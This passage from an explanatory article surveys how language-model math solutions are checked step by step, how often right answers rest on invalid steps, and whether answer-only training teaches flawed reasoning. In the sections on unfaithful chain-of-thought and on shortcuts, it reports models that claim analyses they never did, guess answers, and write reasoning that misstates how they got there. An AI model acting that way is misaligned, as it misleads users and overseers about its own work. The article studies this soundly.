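- If no solution may disappear between one line and the next, the checker accepts the squaring and rejects the last line. It also rejects the careful solver's last line, because the reason for dropping −2 lies in the original equation and not in the line before.
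- If the last line must match the original equation, both solvers pass.

The two solvers' arguments differ by one sentence, which explains that −2 fails because √4 is 2. A program could easily confirm that sentence, but it would first have to detect that the argument needs one there.

### What the formulas leave out

Computer algebra is good for checking equalities and, when it can solve the equations, their solution sets. But much of an argument is in the words between the formulas, and computer algebra can check little of that.

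Whether a step is correct can depend on the direction of an implication, which formulas alone may not show. For example, squaring both sides of −1 = 1 gives 1 = 1. The second equation follows from the first and is true, but a solver who takes this as proof of the first has reasoned backwards. The same formulas could appear in a solution that doesn't make this mistake.

Quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there is", cause similar trouble. "For every number n there is a prime p with p > n" is true, and "there is a prime p such that p > n for every number n" is false, but the only formula in both is p > n. Pandit and colleagues found an error of this kind when they had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps of competition solutions written by three language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that two polynomials are equal at a single point, then treated them as identical and concluded that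 their coefficients match. A checker that tested the equality at that point would have accepted this step.

In another example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and dealt with only one of them. The algebra within a case can be correct even when the list of cases is incomplete. Assuming "without loss of generality, let a ≤ b" can also leave out cases. The assumption is safe when the problem treats a and b alike, since the solver can swap the names. The equation a + 2b = 7 doesn't treat them alike, and the assumption excludes the last two of its three solutions in positive whole numbers, (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 1). Formal proof languages record quantifiers and cases explicitly, but someone has to translate the text into them first.

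### Where one step ends

Whether a step is judged correct depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose a solver writes, "The solutions are 3 and −2. But −2 fails in the original equation, so the only solution is 3." Most markers would accept this as a single step. If each sentence is treated as a separate step, the first is false and the second corrects it.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set the step boundaries in advance by training their model to write one step per line. They then paid people to label the lines, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with solutions from twelve models, some of which put a blank line after every formula while others packed several inferences into a paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had a language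 model insert new ones. This changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. Pandit and colleagues told the models to tag their own steps and discarded responses made up of a few long, dense steps.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning with solutions from 15 models, reports that uneven step sizes still make it hard to apply a uniform marking standard. Long reasoning by newer models is even harder to mark uniformly, because splitting it at blank lines produces a great many fragments. Yang and colleagues trained a model on about 2,000 re-divided examples to write steps that each contain one unit of reasoning.

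How a solution is divided into steps can also change its score. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps are correct. At 0.95 per step, a solution in 5 steps scores 0.77 and one in 15 steps scores 0.46. Unless the scoring model assigns higher probabilities to smaller steps, dividing the same argument into more steps lowers its score.

### Errors that later steps inherit

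A step that applies correct algebra to a wrong number is valid, but its result is usually false. In an example from *ProcessBench*, a solver finds x = 2 when x should be 3, then works correctly from x = 2. A marker has to decide whether to fail the later steps.

One approach is to leave the steps after the first error unlabelled. *ProcessBench* asks only for the earliest error, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps is debatable. Labels in PRM800K also stop at the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues had a further reason for this: finding the first mistake is enough to decide whether a whole solution is correct, so extra labels would cost more and make the comparison with answer-only labels less fair. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) removes everything after the first error from its data.

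Pandit and colleagues mark every step and reject "error carried forward", the examiners' practice of giving credit for correct work based on a wrong earlier result. If step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are marked wrong. They follow the mathematical olympiad, where full marks require the entire solution to be right. A later step that doesn't use the error can still count as correct. The marking instructions in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, also treat a later step as inheriting an error only if it relies on the wrong claim as a premise.

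*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the first failing step and all later steps as incorrect, whether or not they rely on it. If a proof rests on two unrelated lemmas and the first contains a mistake, this rule marks the second wrong too, even if its proof is sound. Judging steps by what they rely on seems closer to what people mean by a correct step, but it takes more work because the marker has to trace what each step uses.

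A missing case poses a puzzle for any of these rules, since there is no text to mark. The *Hard2Verify* guidelines place the error where the solver claims more than the cases cover. Their toy example is a proof about all real numbers, split into positives and negatives, whose treatment of the positives covers only whole numbers. The marker fails the step that concludes the positive case, along with anything that depends on it. If the main proof lacks a whole case, the marker fails its last step. (The toy proof has this fault as well, though the guidelines don't mention it: zero is neither positive nor negative.)

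### Errors that the solver repairs

Models that reason at length often backtrack to correct a mistake. If labelling stops at the first error, the correction gets no label, and a rule that marks every later step as wrong mislabels it. For such text, Yang and colleagues propose marking a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach.

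Another test compared how three process reward models (trained models that score each step), none of which had learned about repairs, judged two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors in the steps, and the other had errors that the solver later corrected. The best model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones, while the worst, Math-Shepherd, accepted 79% and 27%. Whether rejecting a repaired solution is a mistake depends on the purpose. A reader who wants a sound argument can skip the abandoned part, but an examiner might reasonably want a solution without it.

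Monte Carlo labels fail in the opposite direction, because a wrong step gets a good label if the model usually corrects the error and still reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes using a language model to find successful continuations in which a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. Those successes no longer count in the step's favour.

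### Four sets of rules

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) created its labels by having the language model GPT-4o insert predetermined kinds of errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. It counts redundant steps and circular reasoning as errors, so a step can be true and valid but still be labeled wrong.

One of their examples asks for the product (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), then tries the formula for a sum of sines, miscalculates, notes that the sum doesn't help, and gives the right answer, 1/8, without deriving it. Steps 8 to 15 are labeled wrong. Step 9 only states the formula, which is a true identity, so its label makes sense only if "wrong" means "part of a mistaken approach". Step 16, which notes that the mistake didn't change the value, is labeled correct.

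| | PRM800K | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the labels cover | Steps up to the first wrong one | Position of the earliest error | Every step | Every step |
| Origin of the steps | One per line, by a model trained to do so | A second model re-cuts the text | PRM800K solutions, altered by GPT-4o | The solver tags its own |
| True step that doesn't help | Neutral, if a poor suggestion | Not a listed error | Error, if redundant | Not a listed error |
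| Gap in the justification | Negative, if the step is unreasonable | Error if it affects validity | Error, if a necessary condition is missing | Error, if the leap is unfounded |
| Step after an error | No label | No label | Wrong if part of the inserted error | Wrong if it relies on the error |
| Later repair | No label | No label | No separate rule | No separate rule |

*Hard2Verify* requires markers to confirm that the conditions of any theorem the solver uses hold and that the solver states the theorem's conclusion properly. If a solver writes that a second case "follows by a similar argument", the marker has to check that it does.

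Experts can disagree about where a solution goes wrong even when they follow fixed rules. *ProcessBench* used markers with doctoral-level training and gave them reference solutions. Three people marked each solution, and up to two more were added until three agreed. *ProcessBench* discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three markers never agreed. Among the remaining solutions from the hardest problem set, the first three markers had all agreed on 80.1% of those without errors but only 47.8% of those with an error. Finding the first error in a solution is evidently harder than recognising a correct one, and because the disputed solutions were discarded, the remaining labels understate how hard the task is.

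A mismatch between labeling rules can also distort comparisons between verifiers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a verifier that beat one trained on PRM800K on four benchmarks but scored lower on *ProcessBench*. They attribute the lower score partly to labeling, since a step that lacks a justification counts as incorrect in their labels but counts as correct in *ProcessBench* if the solution remains valid.

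### Whether the written steps produced the answer

All of these rules apply to the text the model writes. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that this text may not match what happened inside the network. Text that misrepresents how the model reached its answer is called *unfaithful*.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for university students. These are clearly illogical steps that the solution presents as sound but that a model recognises as illogical when asked separately. The researchers chose 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A language model picked out the steps on which the written argument depends, then answered eight yes-or-no questions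 about each step. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works. For n = 2, it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which fails. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there are no solutions for any n ≥ 2, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. Its response contains no such examination, though a proof is short. If n ≥ 3, then a, b and c must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution. This could be repeated forever, which is impossible for positive integers. If n = 2, then a, b and c must all be divisible by 3, and the same argument works by dividing by 3.

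Arcuschin and colleagues tested some innocent explanations for the shortcuts. Memorised solutions can't explain all of them, because some appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The shortcuts also don't look like random slips, because when the models tried the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions had a shortcut, compared with 18.8% normally. Models trained to reason at length took fewer shortcuts than ordinary ones, and the gap persisted when a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the solutions. The models that produced the solutions all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

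It's less clear that these cases show unfaithfulness rather than bad reasoning. The argument holds only if a model that can recognise an illogical step wouldn't sincerely rely on one, but people often make a mistake while writing and spot it the next day. Claude may really have generalised from one failed attempt, in which case the only unfaithful part is the phrase about a careful examination. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behaviour and have no full account of what happens inside the model.

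Their other experiment is harder to dismiss, though it concerns factual comparisons and not proofs. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, and looked for pairs where a model consistently favoured "yes" to both or "no" to both. This happened in 0.04% to 13.5% of pairs, depending on the model. Signals inside a model partly predicted its bias before it had written any reasoning, which suggests that some of the reasoning came after the model had settled on an answer. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), as summarised by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, later reported a similar result. They trained models to write explanations that convey a checker's verdict, such as whether a formal proof is acceptable, and the explanations could convey the verdict correctly without reflecting how the model had reached its answer.

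A valid proof establishes its conclusion however its author arrived at it, and mathematicians often guess a result long before they can prove it. If a model recalls that 16/64 is 1/4 and only then writes out the division by 16, the division is still correct. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one, but this is too pessimistic for complete proofs.

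The warning matters more when someone treats the steps as evidence about the solver. A tutor who sees a pupil simplify 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16 expects the pupil to be able to simplify 51/68 too. A verified solution from a language model doesn't support that expectation by itself, because the model may not have used the division it wrote down, even for 16/64. Testing the model on 51/68 would show whether it can simplify that fraction as well.

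## How often right answers rest on invalid steps

Estimates of how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning range from about 1% to just over half. The studies differ in their models, their problems and what they count as a flaw. In one study, changing only the definition of a flaw lowers the figure from 16% to 1%.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest overall rate of right answers with unsound reasoning. Two open models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, attempted 146 competition problems that have a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then marked the reasoning in three rounds, with a different marker each time. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the markers found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those (49.6%).

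| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Of these, sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |

The zero is striking but is based on only 13 solutions. If one in five such solutions were sound, a sample of 13 would still contain no sound ones about 5% of the time. Guo and colleagues also misstate the last row's figure in their introduction, where they write that 57.7% of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws. In their results, 57.7% is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning (30 of 52).

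Smaller models have produced somewhat lower figures. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model, also trained with outcome rewards, and found flaws in 152 of the 403 that reached the right answer (38%). Ye and colleagues drew 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and reported flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with right answers, as judged by Claude, a language model.

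### Six ways to be right by accident

Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws of the 4-billion-parameter model into six types:

- *Neglected preconditions* (34 cases). The solver uses an operation without checking that it is allowed. Asked for the largest solution of x² = 2x, for example, a solver might divide both sides by x and answer 2. The division assumes that x isn't zero and so loses the solution x = 0, but 2 is still the largest.
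- *Numerical coincidence* (22). The method is wrong and the numbers happen to agree. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 belongs here. In another case the correct probability is 7/22, and the problem asks for the numerator plus the denominator, 29. The faulty solution arrives at 9/20, and 9 + 20 is also 29.
- *Miracle steps* (21). The right result appears with no derivation. One solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line has x = 73, which is correct.
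- *Inductive overgeneralisation* (21). The solver tries a few cases and declares a rule. One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, failed with some other values, and concluded that there is only one pair. There is, but a few failures don't prove it.
- *Unverified assumptions* (18). The solver adds a condition that the problem doesn't give. A problem in Guo and colleagues' collection states that f(0) = 1008 and that, for every x, f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) and f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5). It asks for f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f is quadratic and got 504, the right answer, although many other functions also fit. A valid solution applies the first inequality three times, which gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5). Both inequalities must then be equalities, and this fixes f(2016).
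- *Outcome irrelevance* (15). The solution contains an error that doesn't reach the answer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example in which Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculates her speed as 60 − 90 = −30 pages an hour, drops the minus sign without comment, and correctly divides the remaining 120 pages by 30 to get 4 hours.

The types aren't equally serious. A teacher would probably fail the miracle step but might not even mention the missing check that x isn't zero. Neglected preconditions, such as that missing check, are the largest group, and together with outcome irrelevance they make up 49 of the 131 cases.

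### What the markers counted as a flaw

Guo and colleagues mark a solution as failed if it has any logical gap. One of their IMO problems asks which composite numbers n have the property that each divisor divides the sum of the next two. The model's solution proves that powers of primes have the property and that a product of two different primes doesn't, but for all other numbers it only asserts that "similar contradictions arise". Those cases are most of the problem, and an olympiad marker would fail the solution too.

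Other verdicts are harsher. In one problem, a station picks each week's password at random from the three (out of four) that it didn't use the week before. Password A is used in week 1, and the question is how likely it is to be used in week 7. The model correctly reasons that A's probability each week is a third of the probability that it wasn't used the week before, and works week by week to 61/243. It then adds an optional check with a general formula, in which two sign errors cancel out. Guo and colleagues present this as a right answer from a doubly flawed process. But the answer doesn't depend on the check, so the solution isn't flawed-correct by the definition used here.

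Mang and colleagues also count some omissions as flaws. In one of their problems, the task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers, where each inner entry is one more than the sum of the two above it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 found that the sums of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit, and concluded without proof that the last digits repeat from there. The conclusion is true, and the missing proof is short. Each row's sum is twice the previous sum plus a number that depends only on the row's position, so the last digits start repeating once the last digits of the sum and the row number both match those of an earlier row.

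In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), judges who were mostly former IMO contestants marked solutions to 112 problems from final-answer competitions, allowing minor omissions. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Both models faced the same problems and rules, so the gap reflects a real difference in how they write solutions. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each errs on about 5% of proofs. Errors of that size matter for a model whose right answers truly rest on invalid proofs 8% of the time.

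Model judges tend to find more flawed solutions than human annotators do. Mang and colleagues had both annotators and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 859 right answers from two versions of their small model. The annotators found 304 flawed, and Gemini flagged 388. Gemini caught nearly all the solutions the annotators had marked as flawed, but about a quarter of its flags were on solutions they had passed, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of "very few spurious accusations". Ye and colleagues' 26.28% also relies on a model judge, Claude. If Claude overcounts in the same proportion, the true rate is closer to 21%.

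### Frontier models

Mang and colleagues also tested larger models on 32 problems for which every right answer from the small model had been flawed. GPT-5's reasoning was sound in most of its right answers, with human markers finding flaws in 4 of 29. They found flaws in 8 of 27 right answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. All these rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were selected. o4-mini also tended to leave out steps, which may have raised its count.

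In the broadest measurement from 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for shortcuts such as guessing a formula or searching numerically for the answer. A panel of up to three language models voted on each solution.

| Model | Right answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|
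| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1, included as a weaker reference | 44.1% |

The panel agreed with expert markers on 75.4% of a test sample. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed, so Ren and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds.

A solution can take a shortcut, however, without containing an invalid step. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. The solution is still a complete proof, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Conversely, when they ran an ordinary step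 checker on solutions with right answers, it flagged local slips in 53.0% of those *without* shortcuts.

They have better evidence that models take shortcuts because they can't derive the answer. They told three models to plan a derivation first, label guesses as guesses, and abstain if they couldn't solve the problem rigorously. In mathematics, the share of answers that were right fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, but the share that were both right and free of shortcuts barely changed, from 41.8% to 40.6%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they were guessing, the second share should have risen.

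*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looked for false steps instead, though in physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 154 right answers to very hard questions, and 24 of those solutions (16%) contained an error, not counting omitted proofs. Physicists and language models both contributed to the labels, and the lead author settled 16 of the 24. Eight of the errors were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that couldn't change the conclusion. Only two solutions (1%) lacked a valid argument for their answer. The share of right answers that rest on invalid steps is therefore between 1% and 6%, depending on how many of the calculation slips one treats as steps the answer relies on.

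The share of right answers that rest on invalid steps has almost certainly fallen, at least for the best models on competition mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in human-validated grading. A model that writes such proofs is unlikely to reason invalidly in half its right answers, as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did. But the decline isn't steady. Ren and colleagues gave successive versions of three model families the same problems and counted shortcuts in all solutions, right or wrong. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus family, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

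### Problems that invite flawed solutions

Right answers rest on invalid steps more often on harder problems, which models are less able to solve properly. In Mang and colleagues' human-marked sample, 14% of right answers had flawed solutions on MATH500, a set of mostly school-level problems, compared with 41% on the AIME (a US competition) and 53% on OlympiadBench.

Shortcut rates depend on more than difficulty. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts least often on PHYBench, one of their hardest collections (16% of solutions), and most often on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (42%). They suggest that the form of the answer may explain the difference, because a solver can test whole numbers one after another but can't easily run through all possible formulas.

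Errors are also easier to miss when only a few answers are plausible. One of the two physics problems solved without a valid argument required counting how many of a system's eigenvalues, which are similar to energies, lie below 14. The model's solution treated two of them as exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right. The same can happen in competitions that require a whole-number answer, when that answer is the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Both 7/22 and 9/20 give 29, so a wrong fraction can still lead to the right answer.

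A model can often answer "find all n" questions correctly by testing small values, without proving that no other solutions exist, because the solutions are often small. One of Guo and colleagues' problems asks when (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. The model tried n from 0 to 6, found that only n = 0 works, made a few more spot checks, and concluded that there were no other solutions. The answer was correct, but the model never ruled out the values it hadn't tried, which is nearly all the difficulty of the problem.

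The model may also have seen the answers to published problems. To test for this, Mang and colleagues made their small model state an answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely attempts. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include it only about 6% of the time. On problems where the model had produced a miracle step, the attempts included the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. This fits with memorisation, but Mang and colleagues accept that the link is only a correlation. For one problem with the answer 809, the attempts also included 807, 808 and 810, which look more like estimates than memories.

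Maximum and minimum problems may be the easiest to guess correctly, because the extreme case is often the most symmetrical one. In one problem from Guo and colleagues, the task is to find the largest possible root m of the polynomial x⁵ − 10x³ + ax² + bx + c, given that all five roots are real. The model guessed that the other four roots are equal. The roots must add up to 0, so each of the four is −m/4, and the coefficient −10 then gives m = 4. This shows that 4 is possible, but not that it is the maximum. The model tried to find an upper limit but only reached √20, about 4.47, and it dismissed the values in between by citing an analysis that it never carried out.

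The missing proof starts from the sum of the squares of all five roots, which is 20. The squares of the four roots other than m therefore add up to 20 − m². Those four roots add up to −m, so their squares add up to at least m²/4, with equality only when all four are the same. Therefore 20 − m² ≥ m²/4, which gives m ≤ 4.

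## What training on final answers alone teaches

The solution that guessed m = 4 by assuming four equal roots would have earned full reward in training, the same as a proof. From cases like this, many researchers conclude that outcome rewards teach models to reason badly. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, for example, write that models internalise unreliable patterns this way. Written out, the argument is short:

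1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. A flawed-correct solution therefore earns as much as a valid one.
3. Training raises the probability of the solutions that earn the most, including every step in them.
4. So training on final answers makes invalid steps more common.

The first three statements are true of GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because the argument covers only the flawed solutions that earn a reward. If an invalid step leads to the right answer once and a wrong one four times, training raises its probability once and lowers it four times.

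### Why valid reasoning should win on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) base the strongest reply on this omission in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. For a given problem, let $v$ be the probability that the model reasons validly, $a$ the probability that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, and $b$ the same probability for invalid reasoning. They assume that valid reasoning is more likely than invalid reasoning to reach the right answer, so $a > b$.

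With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward of a large group is close to

$$\mu = va + (1 - v)b$$

A valid solution earns $a$ on average and an invalid one earns $b$. Subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the expected advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1 - v)(a - b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{-v(a - b)}{\sigma}$$

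If the model reasons validly some of the time but not always, the first is positive and the second is negative, because $a > b$. GRPO therefore makes valid reasoning more likely on average, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

The assumption usually holds. A complete and valid argument gives a wrong answer only if the solver misreports the result, so $a$ is close to 1, and $b$ would have to be just as high for the assumption to fail. This can happen on a single problem. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 always gives 1/4, the right answer, so $b$ is 1 if every invalid solution uses this trick. If a solver who divides properly misreports the result one time in twenty, $a$ is 0.95, and training on that problem favours the trick. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, in which a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers.

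A more serious worry is that the algebra doesn't depend on what "valid" means, so it works for any trait that correlates with right answers. Wen and colleagues substitute long and short solutions for valid and invalid ones to explain why solutions grow longer during training. By the same reasoning, training would produce more guessing if guesses were right more often than the model's other attempts.

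### Two groups of eight attempts

Suppose a model attempts an easier problem eight times and a hard problem eight times.

| Problem | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 3 valid, right answer | 1 | +1 |
| Easier | 1 flawed, right answer | 1 | +1 |
| Easier | 4 flawed, wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Hard | 1 flawed, right answer by luck | 1 | +2.65 |
| Hard | 7 flawed, wrong answer | 0 | −0.38 |

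On the easier problem, the solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning gets +1, the same as a valid solution, as critics complain. But the five flawed solutions average (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, while the valid ones average +1. The theorem gives the same numbers, with $v$ = 3/8, $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 1/5.

None of the eight solutions to the hard problem is valid. The lucky one gets √7, about 2.65, nearly as much as the three valid solutions to the easier problem combined. The average over all eight is zero, as the formula predicts for $v = 0$. Training therefore cannot reinforce valid reasoning, and only moves probability from the unlucky solutions to the lucky one.

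So the reply holds only where valid solutions turn up among the samples. Whether the lucky solution does lasting harm depends on how often the same habit gives the right answer on other problems. Training would soon discourage striking out digits, because it fails on other fractions, but testing only small values on "find all n" problems is harder to unlearn because it often gives the right answer.

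Real training runs contain many problems like the hard one. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models with GRPO and looked at the problems each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They excluded problems the model never solved during training. On about half of the rest, the model still succeeded less than 10% of the time at the end of training, even though it had been rewarded for right answers along the way.

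To rule out a shortage of right answers as the cause, Chen and colleagues fixed every group at one right and seven wrong solutions, the same proportions as in the hard problem above. They drew extra samples and, where necessary, reused right solutions from earlier in the run. There was still a gap between the problems that improved and those that didn't.

The language model GPT-5-mini then marked the reasoning in solutions with right answers. It gave lower marks on the problems that never improved, and the difference grew during training. One of these problems asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so the volume is 32. The model being trained described a flat square, gave it corners with negative coordinates, calculated its area as 256 when it is 128, and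 took an eighth of 256 to get 32.

These results are some evidence against both sides. Rewarding final answers didn't fix the reasoning on such problems, but it didn't make lucky solutions more common either, or the success rate would have risen. In longer runs, the success rate on some of these problems jumped while performance on separate test problems fell, which looks like memorisation. All three models were tiny by current standards (at most 3 billion parameters), and a stronger model would reason validly on many of the problems they failed on.

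### A metric that counts the reasoning

Wen and colleagues address a dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model. The usual measure of what a model can do with many attempts is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. They cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that with enough attempts a base model catches up with the version trained with reinforcement learning and can overtake it. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that training only makes the model quicker to find arguments it could already produce.

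Wen and colleagues object that a base model given a thousand attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by accident. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning), counts a solution only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. If $C$ of $G$ sampled solutions have the right answer and $D$ of those have approved reasoning, the two measures for one problem are

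$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that K solutions drawn from the G contain no success. On the easier problem above, $C$ is 4 and, with a perfect judge, $D$ is 3, so Pass@2 is 0.79 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.64. On the hard problem, Pass@8 is 1 and CoT-Pass@8 is 0.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had reported, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K. The difference was less apparent on two easier collections, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a collection with many physics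 problems.

One problem that the base model got right by accident concerns a rhombus with its corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the squared diagonal BD² for every such rhombus. The model falsely claimed that the rhombus must be a square, for which BD² is 960. But it also misplaced a corner, which halved its result to 480, the right answer.

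There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged them. It was prompted to look for missing steps and for mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts, even when the answer was right, and then to give a yes or no. It judged each solution three times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required one, two or all three verdicts to be yes, and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. If the judge passed flawed solutions 20% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass a flawed solution all three times less than 1% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same model can miss the same mistake each time.

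In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this judge and two larger ones under the original procedure. They made small automatic edits to each of 720 solutions with right answers.

| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash approves | Qwen3.6 approves | Original judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
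| Final answer changed, reasoning left alone | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The two larger judges reacted mostly to mismatches between the reasoning and the answer, and they approved more often when the same wrong number appeared in both. The original judge approved most solutions even when the answer was wrong.

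This test is slightly unfair to the judges, because Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each altered number mattered to later steps, and a reader might reasonably treat some of the edits as typos. The mistakes in the rhombus solution are much cruder, and the original judge flagged them. The experiments by Wen and colleagues are therefore decent evidence that training on answers reduced glaring errors in one model, but they do little to show that the remaining solutions were rigorous.

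CoT-Pass@64 is also less informative for newer models. A problem counts if just one of 64 solutions is approved, and newer models usually produce dozens of right answers to the problems they solve. Taşaltı and colleagues found that the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and only 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The share of right answers that a judge approves is more informative, and it rose from 61.6% to 94.8%, though the judge they used doesn't detect altered numbers.

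### Right answers and step errors

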